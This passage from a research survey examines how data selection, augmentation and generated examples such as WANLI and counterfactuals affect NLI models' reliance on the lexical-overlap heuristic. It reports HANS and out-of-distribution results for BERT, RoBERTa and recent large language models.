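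Most of the improvement was also outside the lexical-overlap category. Accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs together rose only from 72.4% to 73.3% in that category, compared with 52.7% to 66.5% in the subsequence category.

The more recent *UNMASK* automates the work of identifying surface patterns. GPT-4o is given batches of unlabelled sentence pairs and generates candidate patterns as short pieces of code. Statistical tests on labelled data then narrow the candidates from 625 to ten. Three of the ten concern overlap, such as whether the sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one.

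To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, one can have GPT-4o edit sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and have another language model check the edits. Removing the overlap patterns lowered the probability BERT gave to entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. This shows that BERT responds to overlap even when the label stays the same. But the edits only reduce overlap, so unlike HANS, they don't test whether BERT predicts entailment when high overlap is misleading.

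The most successful version for BERT-base combines a product of experts, built on the confirmed patterns, with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three runs. The standard error of the average is therefore about 11 points, so the improvement is probably real, but a single run could easily score 35% or 73%.

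The increase of almost 45 points is larger than minimax training achieved on the same kind of pair, but the baseline was much lower (9.5% against 51.2%) and the final score was also lower (54.3% against 71.4%). Different training settings may explain the low baseline. The ordinary BERT model in *UNMASK* trained for five epochs with 1,024 pairs per update, or about 1,900 updates, compared with about 36,800 in the more usual set-up. Since BERT learns counterexamples late, some of the improvement might also have come from training for longer.

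The same method raised RoBERTa-base's score on HANS from 74.5% to 78.6%. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, RoBERTa-base already did better than BERT-base did with any of these methods.

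## Generating new examples instead of selecting old ones

Selection and reweighting can give counterexamples more influence on a model, but they can't add new ones. MultiNLI has only a few hundred counterexamples with complete overlap, too few to cover many grammatical constructions. Several groups have therefore written new examples, and one used ambiguity to decide what to write.

### Adding pairs built like HANS

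In the most direct version of this approach, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS, half of them non-entailed, and retrained their models on MultiNLI plus these pairs. By their counts of full-overlap pairs, the addition lowers the heuristic's success rate in the training data from 89% to 53%. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

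A model that ignores word order gained much less. It got 26% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Counterexamples can teach a model to use word order only if the model has access to it.

BERT's perfect score could just mean that it had memorised thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time leaving six sentence types out of the added pairs and testing on those six. BERT's results on lexical-overlap pairs were uneven:

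| Construction in the premise | Not entailed, MultiNLI only | Not entailed, type left out | Entailed, MultiNLI only | Entailed, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

BERT also got every subject-object swap right when the added pairs contained none, up from 0%.

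For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the added pairs included neither the entailed nor the non-entailed version, and BERT transferred what it had learned from other constructions. For conjunctions and passives, the added pairs left out only the version being tested. BERT failed three of those four tests, probably because it had linked each construction with the only label that construction had in the added pairs.

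McCoy and colleagues also measured transfer to their second test of overlap, which uses comparisons such as "The cat is nastier than the dog". Accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because HANS sentences are mostly short. Accuracy on entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, so BERT was not simply answering "entailment" less often regardless of the correct label.

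### Swapping subjects and objects in real sentences

Adding far fewer examples also helps. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, swapped the subject and object of hypotheses from MultiNLI. The original hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", became the premise, and the swapped version, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", became its non-entailed hypothesis. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each size.

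They also tried a mixture of swaps and passives. Some of the passive pairs are entailed, such as the El Greco sentence followed by "16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection". As before, the gap is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100:

| Pairs added to MultiNLI | Overlap pairs, not entailed | Overlap pairs, entailed | Gap on overlap pairs | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 96% | 24 | 57% |
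| 101 swaps | 46% | 93% | 39 | 60% |
| 405 swaps | 71% | 77% | 48 | 63% |
| 1,215 swaps | 73% | 77% | 50 | 62% |
| 405 swaps and passives | 64% | 92% | 56 | 65% |

MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout. With 1,215 swaps, the gap between entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs doubled, so BERT got better at telling them apart, but the gain on non-entailed pairs came with a 19-point drop on entailed ones. Min and colleagues prefer swaps alone because they judge the methods by the non-entailed pairs. The mixture produced a larger gap, presumably because its entailed pairs kept BERT from treating reordered words as a sign of non-entailment.

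Another version kept the original MultiNLI premise and changed only the hypothesis. For example, the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" lacks the hypothesis's verb "contain", so the pair is not a counterexample with complete word overlap. With 1,215 pairs of this kind, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs reached 44%, compared with 73% for the better version. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not help significantly.

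The swaps also improved other constructions. With 1,215 swaps, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents this grammar after pretraining, but that training on MultiNLI does little to teach the model to use it. Passives may be an exception, since accuracy on them rose only from 1% to 13%.

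Accuracy on non-entailed pairs also stayed low for the subsequence heuristic (23%) and the constituent heuristic (18%). This is why the overall HANS scores are below the about 70% that BERT-base reached with a second pass over forgettable examples.

### How WANLI grows new examples from ambiguous ones

Both of these methods require knowing the shortcut in advance. Liu and colleagues instead used ambiguity to find what MultiNLI lacks, and then had a language model write more of it. They built the WANLI dataset in five steps:

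1. Train RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and take the quarter of each label's pairs with the highest variability as seeds.
2. For each seed, find the four pairs with the same label that the model represents most similarly.
3. Show all five pairs to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and sample five new pairs that follow the same pattern.
4. Discard defective pairs, then keep the half that looks most ambiguous to the RoBERTa model.
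5. Have two crowd workers label each remaining pair, with the option to revise or discard it.

In one seed example, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent probability of being defect free, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. From this seed and its neighbours, GPT-3 generated the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

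The filter in step 4 cannot use ordinary variability, because a new pair has no trusted label and was not in the model's training data. Instead, Liu and colleagues run each new pair through the copies of the model saved after each epoch. They compute the standard deviation of each label's probability across those copies and use the largest of the three as their estimate of variability. On held-out MultiNLI pairs, this estimate had a correlation of only 0.53 with true variability (28% of the variance), so the filter is only a rough test of ambiguity.

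GPT-3 generated 372,404 usable pairs from 98,176 seeds. Liu and colleagues discarded 79,278 of them, more than a fifth, because the premise and hypothesis were identical apart from punctuation and capitalization. Such pairs directly support the overlap heuristic, so this routine cleaning may itself have improved performance on HANS. Workers reviewed 118,724 of the pairs that passed the filter, and 107,885 remained in the final dataset.

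### WANLI against ambiguous MultiNLI pairs

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WANLI, on all of MultiNLI, and on three subsets of MultiNLI as large as WANLI's training set:

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | AdversarialNLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% |
| Random MultiNLI | 103,000 | 71.2% | 29.0% | 64.7% |
| MultiNLI filtered with AFLite | 103,000 | 73.7% | 33.1% | 60.5% |
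| Most ambiguous MultiNLI | 103,000 | 74.9% | 32.7% | 65.0% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% |

Training on WANLI instead of all of MultiNLI raised accuracy by 11.2 points on HANS and 8.8 on AdversarialNLI, although the model trained for only about a quarter as many steps. But accuracy on MultiNLI's matched development set fell from 90.3% to 80.2%. T5-base, a different kind of model that wasn't used to build WANLI, improved by similar amounts, from 76.4% to 86.3% on HANS and from 30.6% to 38.2% on AdversarialNLI.

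These HANS scores are not split by label, but the model could score 89.3% overall only by getting at least 78.6% of the non-entailed pairs right. Reif and Schwartz found that RoBERTa-large gets about 56% of them right after training on all of MultiNLI. Training on WANLI therefore reduced the wrong "entailment" answers that the heuristic predicts. Label balance probably doesn't explain the reduction, since 37% of WANLI's training pairs are entailed, slightly more than in MultiNLI.

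The three MultiNLI subsets matter more for the original proposal because they come close to providing the HANS comparison missing from the dataset cartography experiments. Training on the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI gave a HANS score 3.8 points higher than training on a random quarter, but 3.2 points lower than training on the full dataset. The 3.8-point difference is suggestive at best, because HANS scores vary so much between runs.

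The gain on NLI Diagnostics did not reappear either. Models trained on the most ambiguous quarter of the dataset scored 3.5 points below models trained on all of it, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues found a 1.9-point gain from training on the most ambiguous third. Differences in subset size, tuning and the choice of runs could explain the discrepancy.

Adding all of MultiNLI to WANLI lowered the HANS score to 82.0%, perhaps because MultiNLI's many easy pairs bring back the overlap cue. Adding pairs with high overlap doesn't guarantee much improvement either. When Liu and colleagues added Tailor, a set of SNLI pairs altered to have high overlap, the score rose only from 78.1% to 79.0%.

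### Counterfactuals from people and language models

Another way to write new examples is to edit an existing pair just enough to change its label, which produces a *counterfactual*. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared SNLI data containing such edits, written by humans, with ordinary SNLI data of similar size. The edits did not improve generalisation, and they could make models less robust on challenge examples.

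Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to edit examples. He looked for two-word phrases that predict the label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", and sampled pairs whose hypotheses contain them. GPT-5-mini then changed the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edited the premise so that two boys on a trampoline were inside, which turned entailment into contradiction. Two language models checked each edit, and both had to approve it.

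This produced 14,631 counterfactuals, each matched with its original. Román Jaimes then further trained an ELECTRA-Small model, already trained on SNLI, in two ways. The first used only the matched pairs. The second, *dynamic balanced sampling*, added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn each epoch, to preserve what the model had already learned.

| Training | SNLI validation set | Counterfactual test set | Both members of a match correct |
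|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then matched pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then matched pairs plus fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The test set has 468 originals and their 468 counterfactuals. Each original and its counterfactual have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a model that ignores the premise can't get both right, which makes the test set a clean control for giveaway phrases. Further training on the fresh SNLI pairs also preserved most of the ordinary accuracy, but it doubled the number of training steps per epoch, so the two kinds of further training differ in steps per epoch as well as data.

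However, the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the test is close to in-distribution for the retrained models. Both sets also contain few neutral pairs (about one in six in the test set), and a model could learn to exploit this imbalance.

The experiment does not measure overlap, and Román Jaimes did not test on HANS. Some of the edits might strengthen the overlap heuristic. To make a pair entailed, GPT-5-mini had to write a premise that explicitly confirms the hypothesis, and the easiest way to do that is to reuse the hypothesis's words.

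### How much of the gain comes from ambiguity

Román Jaimes, McCoy and colleagues, and Min and colleagues all chose their examples without measuring ambiguity, so only WANLI provides direct evidence about it. At equal size, training on WANLI gives a HANS score about 18 points higher than training on random MultiNLI pairs. Choosing ambiguous pairs within MultiNLI accounts for roughly four of those points. The other 14 come from some part of the process of generating, filtering and labelling new examples, and ambiguity is only one factor in that process.

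Generation alone is unlikely to be the cause. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama-2-7B to write pairs like those in MultiNLI and used the pairs without checking their quality. The generated data kept the shortcut. When every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, the pair was labelled entailment 92% of the time, compared with 90% in MultiNLI. Further training on the generated pairs had no consistent effect on HANS accuracy, and training on real MultiNLI pairs usually helped more or hurt less.

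The workers' labels probably matter more. A third of the pairs that passed WANLI's filter were meant to be contradictions, but only 15% of the final pairs have that label. An automatic pipeline would have kept many of the wrong labels. Where two workers disagreed, Liu and colleagues chose one of their labels at random. When two of the researchers labelled 80 such pairs, they agreed on only 49%. So some of WANLI's pairs are ambiguous to people as well as to the model, and it's unclear whether those pairs help.

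WANLI may also be more varied than MultiNLI. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1.5 million pairs from WANLI examples, then trained DeBERTaV3-large on many subsets of 10,000 or 50,000 pairs. For each subset, they measured in how many different directions its examples would push a small model's parameters. A subset whose examples all push the same way scores 1, and one spread evenly over 50 unrelated directions scores 50. Among subsets of equal size, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with average performance on seven OOD tests, including HANS.

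Variety is therefore a serious alternative to ambiguity as an explanation for OOD gains. But every subset came from WANLI, so the experiment does not compare ambiguous seeds with ordinary ones, and we can learn little about HANS from an average over seven tests. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) also suggests that variety helps. Its generated pairs cover many subjects and premise lengths, and a small T5 model trained on them did about 7% better than the best of the alternatives, which included WANLI, on eleven tests of factual consistency, though those tests don't isolate overlap either.

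The decisive experiment would be to rerun WANLI's procedure once with random seeds and once without the ambiguity filter. Liu and colleagues say they could not afford such comparisons. GPT-3 cost only $678, but human review cost about $28,500, at 12 cents per label and two labels per pair. Versions with 20,000 pairs would cost about $4,800 each to label and could show whether ambiguous seeds produce a better HANS score than random ones.

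## Data selection for large language models

Most of the experiments so far used models like BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Larger models tend to rely less on word overlap even when nobody selects their training data, so there is less of this reliance for data selection to remove. Researchers often have to fine-tune the largest models through the provider's servers, where they can choose the training examples but can't change the training procedure or observe it as it runs.

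### What size and longer training change

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They ran each model six times, with different seeds and learning rates, and report medians. The gap in the last column is again the sum of the two HANS accuracies minus 100:

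| Model | Epochs | MultiNLI | HANS overlap, entailed | HANS overlap, not entailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.9 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 5.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 18.7 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 74.8 |
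| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 92.0 |

After six epochs, RoBERTa-large nearly solves the non-entailed pairs in HANS without any data selection. Minimax training, which gives more weight to hard examples, brought BERT-base to only 71.4% on the same pairs. Training for six epochs instead of one changed MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

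Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap as accuracy on entailed pairs minus accuracy on non-entailed pairs. With longer training, this gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 for BERT-base, mostly because the model answered "entailment" less often. A model that answers at random would also have a gap close to zero, and after six epochs BERT-base still answered "entailment" on 62% of the entailed pairs and 56.5% of the non-entailed ones. BERT-large and RoBERTa both reduced the gap and got better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

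The effect of size is weaker on other tasks. On PAWS, where the model has to recognise paraphrased questions, RoBERTa-large still labelled about 76% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases after six epochs. In a reading comprehension test with high overlap, a larger model did better but longer training made almost no difference.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models' advantage comes from pretraining. They compared the perplexity of large and small models on unseen sentences, where lower perplexity means better word predictions. The large models' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower on common kinds of sentence and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. Counterexamples to the overlap heuristic are also rare, so a model that is better at learning unusual cases should learn more from them. This evidence is indirect, because the improbable sentences were not counterexamples.

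### HANS results for recent language models

Models with billions of parameters still have trouble with HANS, so size alone is not enough. The fine-tuned models in the next table come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. The others were prompted without fine-tuning or examples. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, and Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested the other three in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*.

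| Model | Use | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 92.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | prompted | 72.8% | 65.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompted | 82.6% | 73.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-235B | prompted | 86.3% | 76.2% | not reported | not reported |
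| GPT-4o | prompted | 91% | 82% | not reported | not reported |

The fine-tuned models still often predicted "entailment" for non-entailed pairs. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 61% of them, compared with about 44% for RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of MultiNLI, even though Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters.

A likely reason is that the two language models trained on only a small part of MultiNLI. A random 10,000 pairs would contain about 7 counterexamples with complete overlap by McCoy and colleagues' count, or about 19 by Tu and colleagues' looser count. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. This may limit how far the model moves from its first, simple solution. Their remedy adds written guidance to the training objective, describing both the intended principle and the misleading rule. It raised accuracy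 on non-entailed pairs to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, which is still about chance.

The prompted models are harder to judge because their scores are not split by label. GPT-4o must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right to reach 82% overall. Qwen3-235B might have got as few as 52% right. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's overall score to 79.8%.

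Another result from Min, Yang and Wein illustrates the danger of relying on HANS scores alone. When they added a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The descriptions exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model rejected more entailments of every kind.

### Tests on newer models

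Sun and colleagues looked for the overlap heuristic in GPT-5.1 by giving it MultiNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label. The model favoured "entailment" when more than 80% of the words overlapped. It also did so for pairs with similar meanings, choosing "entailment" 40.7% of the time instead of 33.3%. Wrong labels could account for some of this. If some of the very similar pairs labelled "neutral" are really entailments, a perfect model would also answer "entailment" more than a third of the time.

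They then built 6,000 pairs that each contain five cues for entailment, including high overlap, a short hypothesis and a hedging word such as "might". Each label applies to a third of the pairs. Answering directly, GPT-5.1 got 55.8% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 61.1%. When the models reasoned at length first, their scores rose only to 57.1% and 63.4%. In a version with three of the five cues per pair, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9% but barely changed Claude's (81.9% to 82.3%).

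Some labels are open to dispute. In the neutral pairs, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and the hypothesis calls this person "he". The label is neutral because Alex might be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Alex. A model that read every neutral pair this way and made no other mistakes would score 67%, so the dispute can't explain all the errors. The test also can't show how much of the effect comes from overlap, because the other cues are always present. This study did not test GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7 on HANS.

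### Selecting examples for GPT-4o-mini

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested data selection on models they could fine-tune only through a provider. They kept the training set at 10,000 SNLI pairs, which costs about $5 per run with GPT-4o-mini, and changed part of it:

1. Fine-tune the model on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs.
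2. Score another 10,000 pairs for difficulty.
3. Pick up to 500 difficult pairs for each label.
4. Swap them in for the same number of random training pairs with the same label.
5. Fine-tune the original model again on the altered set.

The 500 pairs are 5% of the training set, but with three labels the swap can replace 1,500 pairs, or 15%.

Dataset cartography isn't possible here, because the provider doesn't reveal how the model's predictions change during training. Stacey and colleagues therefore used prediction entropy after a single training run instead of variability. They also tried selecting pairs that the fine-tuned model misclassified and, separately, pairs that the model before fine-tuning rated most difficult on a scale from 1 to 10. A fourth method joined three hypotheses about the same premise into one longer hypothesis, which is entailed only if all three parts are.

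The OOD test sets were divided by difficulty. The harder group consists of those on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%: the three rounds of AdversarialNLI, WANLI, COPA-NLI (which tests cause and effect), and a test of implied meaning. The easier group includes MultiNLI, SciTail, and a fact-checking set.

Fine-tuning on the random pairs raised accuracy on SNLI from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered it on the harder sets from 64.75% to 59.62%. Gemini-2.0-Flash fell further on the harder sets, from 76.85% to 65.90%. Before fine-tuning, the models were prompted with three worked examples and wrote out their reasoning, but the fine-tuned models gave only a label, so some of the loss may come from skipping the reasoning.

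Averaged over five seeds, the selection methods gave these results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Pairs swapped in | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets | Wrong labels among 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.62% | 79.63% | 4% |
| Random | 59.51% | 79.16% | not reported |
| Misclassified | 59.39% | 78.62% | 54% |
| Rated difficult | 60.46% | 79.92% | 16% |
| Three hypotheses joined | 60.77% | 78.93% | not reported |
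| High entropy | 61.07% | 80.28% | 24% |

Training on high-entropy pairs gave the largest gain, 1.45 points on the harder sets. Pairs rated difficult gave a gain of 0.84 points, and misclassified pairs gave none.

The choice of model mattered far more than data selection. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, scored 48.4% on the harder sets, 11 points below GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 random pairs. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that some of that lead could come from test data in GPT-4o-mini's pretraining.

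### Five seeds and twenty

With five seeds, the 1.45-point gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the harder sets varies a lot between training runs, so two five-run averages can easily differ by a point or more by chance. On COPA-NLI, the standard deviation across runs with high-entropy pairs was 5.5 points.

Stacey and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 20 seeds. The average rose from 59.57% to 60.51%, a gain of 0.94 points, which was smaller than before but this time statistically significant. An average of 20 runs has half the standard error of an average of five, so 0.94 points is the better estimate, and a smaller gain can reach significance.

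Most of the average gain comes from one test set, COPA-NLI. With 20 seeds, accuracy on COPA-NLI rose by 4.4 points, which adds 0.74 points to the average over six sets. Accuracy on the other five sets rose by only about 0.2 points on average, and on WANLI by 0.02. Significance here means that the gain would probably reappear in new training runs, not that it would appear on a new test set.

The results were more encouraging with MultiNLI as the training data. Training on high-entropy pairs again improved accuracy on the harder sets, by 1.42 points, and the gains were spread more evenly, with about two points on each round of AdversarialNLI. COPA-NLI contributed nothing to the improvement because the model stayed at 50%, which is chance.

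Replacing more of the training data with high-entropy pairs did not help on the harder sets. Accuracy was 59.4% when Stacey and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the data and 60.2% when they replaced up to 45%. They suggest that difficult examples may become over-represented. But with five seeds, these differences are about as large as one would expect from chance, and accuracy on the easier sets kept rising, to 81.3%.

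### Why misclassified pairs did not help

Wrong labels are the obvious explanation for why selecting misclassified pairs failed. One of the researchers checked 50 examples per method and disagreed with 54% of the labels on misclassified pairs, compared with 24% for high-entropy pairs. The samples are small and NLI labels are often debatable, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The number of useful examples may matter as much as the share of mislabelled ones. If the model was as accurate on the 10,000 candidates as on SNLI's test set, it misclassified about 750 of them, compared with the 1,500 high-entropy pairs. At the measured error rates, each method would have added about 400 wrong labels, but the misclassified set would have added only about 350 correctly labelled difficult pairs, while the high-entropy set would have added more than 1,100.

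When Stacey and colleagues kept only the high-entropy pairs that the model had classified correctly, accuracy on the harder sets fell back to 59.5%, erasing the benefit of high-entropy selection. Some of the pairs that a model gets wrong are apparently useful for training, even though others are mislabeled. Most of the drop came from COPA-NLI, so it may be partly chance.

### What the selected pairs can do about overlap

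These experiments support the claim that selection can raise out-of-distribution accuracy, by about a point on difficult test sets. They don't test whether selection reduces reliance on word overlap, because they don't include HANS or a similar test set. COPA-NLI, which accounts for most of the gain after training on SNLI, mainly tests something other than overlap. In one example, an item came in bubble wrap, and the model must decide whether "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small".

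High-entropy selection also may not reduce reliance on the heuristic much. A model that follows the heuristic gets counterexamples wrong with high confidence, so selecting for high entropy would miss them. Selecting misclassified pairs would find them, but would also select many mislabeled pairs.

The other reason is that counterexamples are too rare. By the 2018 counts for SNLI, a random 10,000 pairs contain about 290 entailed hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise and about 13 non-entailed ones. Suppose selection found all 13 counterexamples in 10,000 candidates and added no supporting examples. The random removals would leave about 250 supporting examples and 11 of the original counterexamples. The heuristic would still be right on 91% of the full-overlap pairs in the training data, down from 96%.

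Removing easy pairs could lower that figure further. Stacey and colleagues found that replacing the lowest-entropy pairs instead of random ones made little difference to OOD accuracy (60.7% against 61.1% on the harder sets). The effect on HANS is unknown.

### Replacing pairs with generated ones

Stacey and colleagues also replaced the same share of the training data with pairs that a language model wrote on 51 subjects, from railways to legal contracts. The premise is one sentence long in the simple version and four sentences long in the complex version. For the complex version, the researchers also prompted the model to write a hypothesis that depends on several of those sentences or on a detail that is easy to miss. The model then labelled each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs that received the same label every time.

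| Model | Pairs swapped in | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 59.62% | 79.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple | 58.81% | 83.29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Complex | 60.87% | 82.24% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | None | 65.90% | 81.38% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Simple | 64.40% | 83.63% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Complex | 68.72% | 83.53% |
| Command R | None | 59.48% | 82.51% |
| Command R | Simple | 56.45% | 83.64% |
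| Command R | Complex | 58.24% | 83.78% |

Simple pairs helped all three models on the easier sets. SNLI's premises are all photo captions, so the new pairs probably helped by covering other subjects. That would explain why they brought no gain on the easier sets when the training data came from MultiNLI, which already covers five genres.

Replacing human pairs with simple ones lowered every model's accuracy on the harder sets. Stacey and colleagues attribute this to the simple pairs' low difficulty. In the manual check, these pairs were rated 3.4 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.8 for ordinary SNLI pairs and 4.5 for complex generated ones.

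GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell mainly on the test of implied meaning, from 61% to 52%. On average, its accuracy on the other five harder sets rose by 0.9 points. In one example from the implied-meaning test, neighbours whisper about a woman who litters her own garden, and the hypothesis is that they dislike her neglect. All the pairs in this test are entailed, so the lower accuracy means that the model more often rejected inferences that the premise doesn't state outright.

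Complex pairs significantly improved results on the harder sets, by 1.25 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.82 for Gemini. Gemini's gains extended to all six sets. Command R got worse, possibly because its generated pairs came from GPT-4o-mini instead of Command R itself. Without label checking, the complex pairs lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the harder sets to 58.6%.

Even the best of these results, Gemini's 68.7% on the harder sets after fine-tuning on complex pairs, was below the 76.9% the model scored before any fine-tuning, when it wrote out its reasoning.
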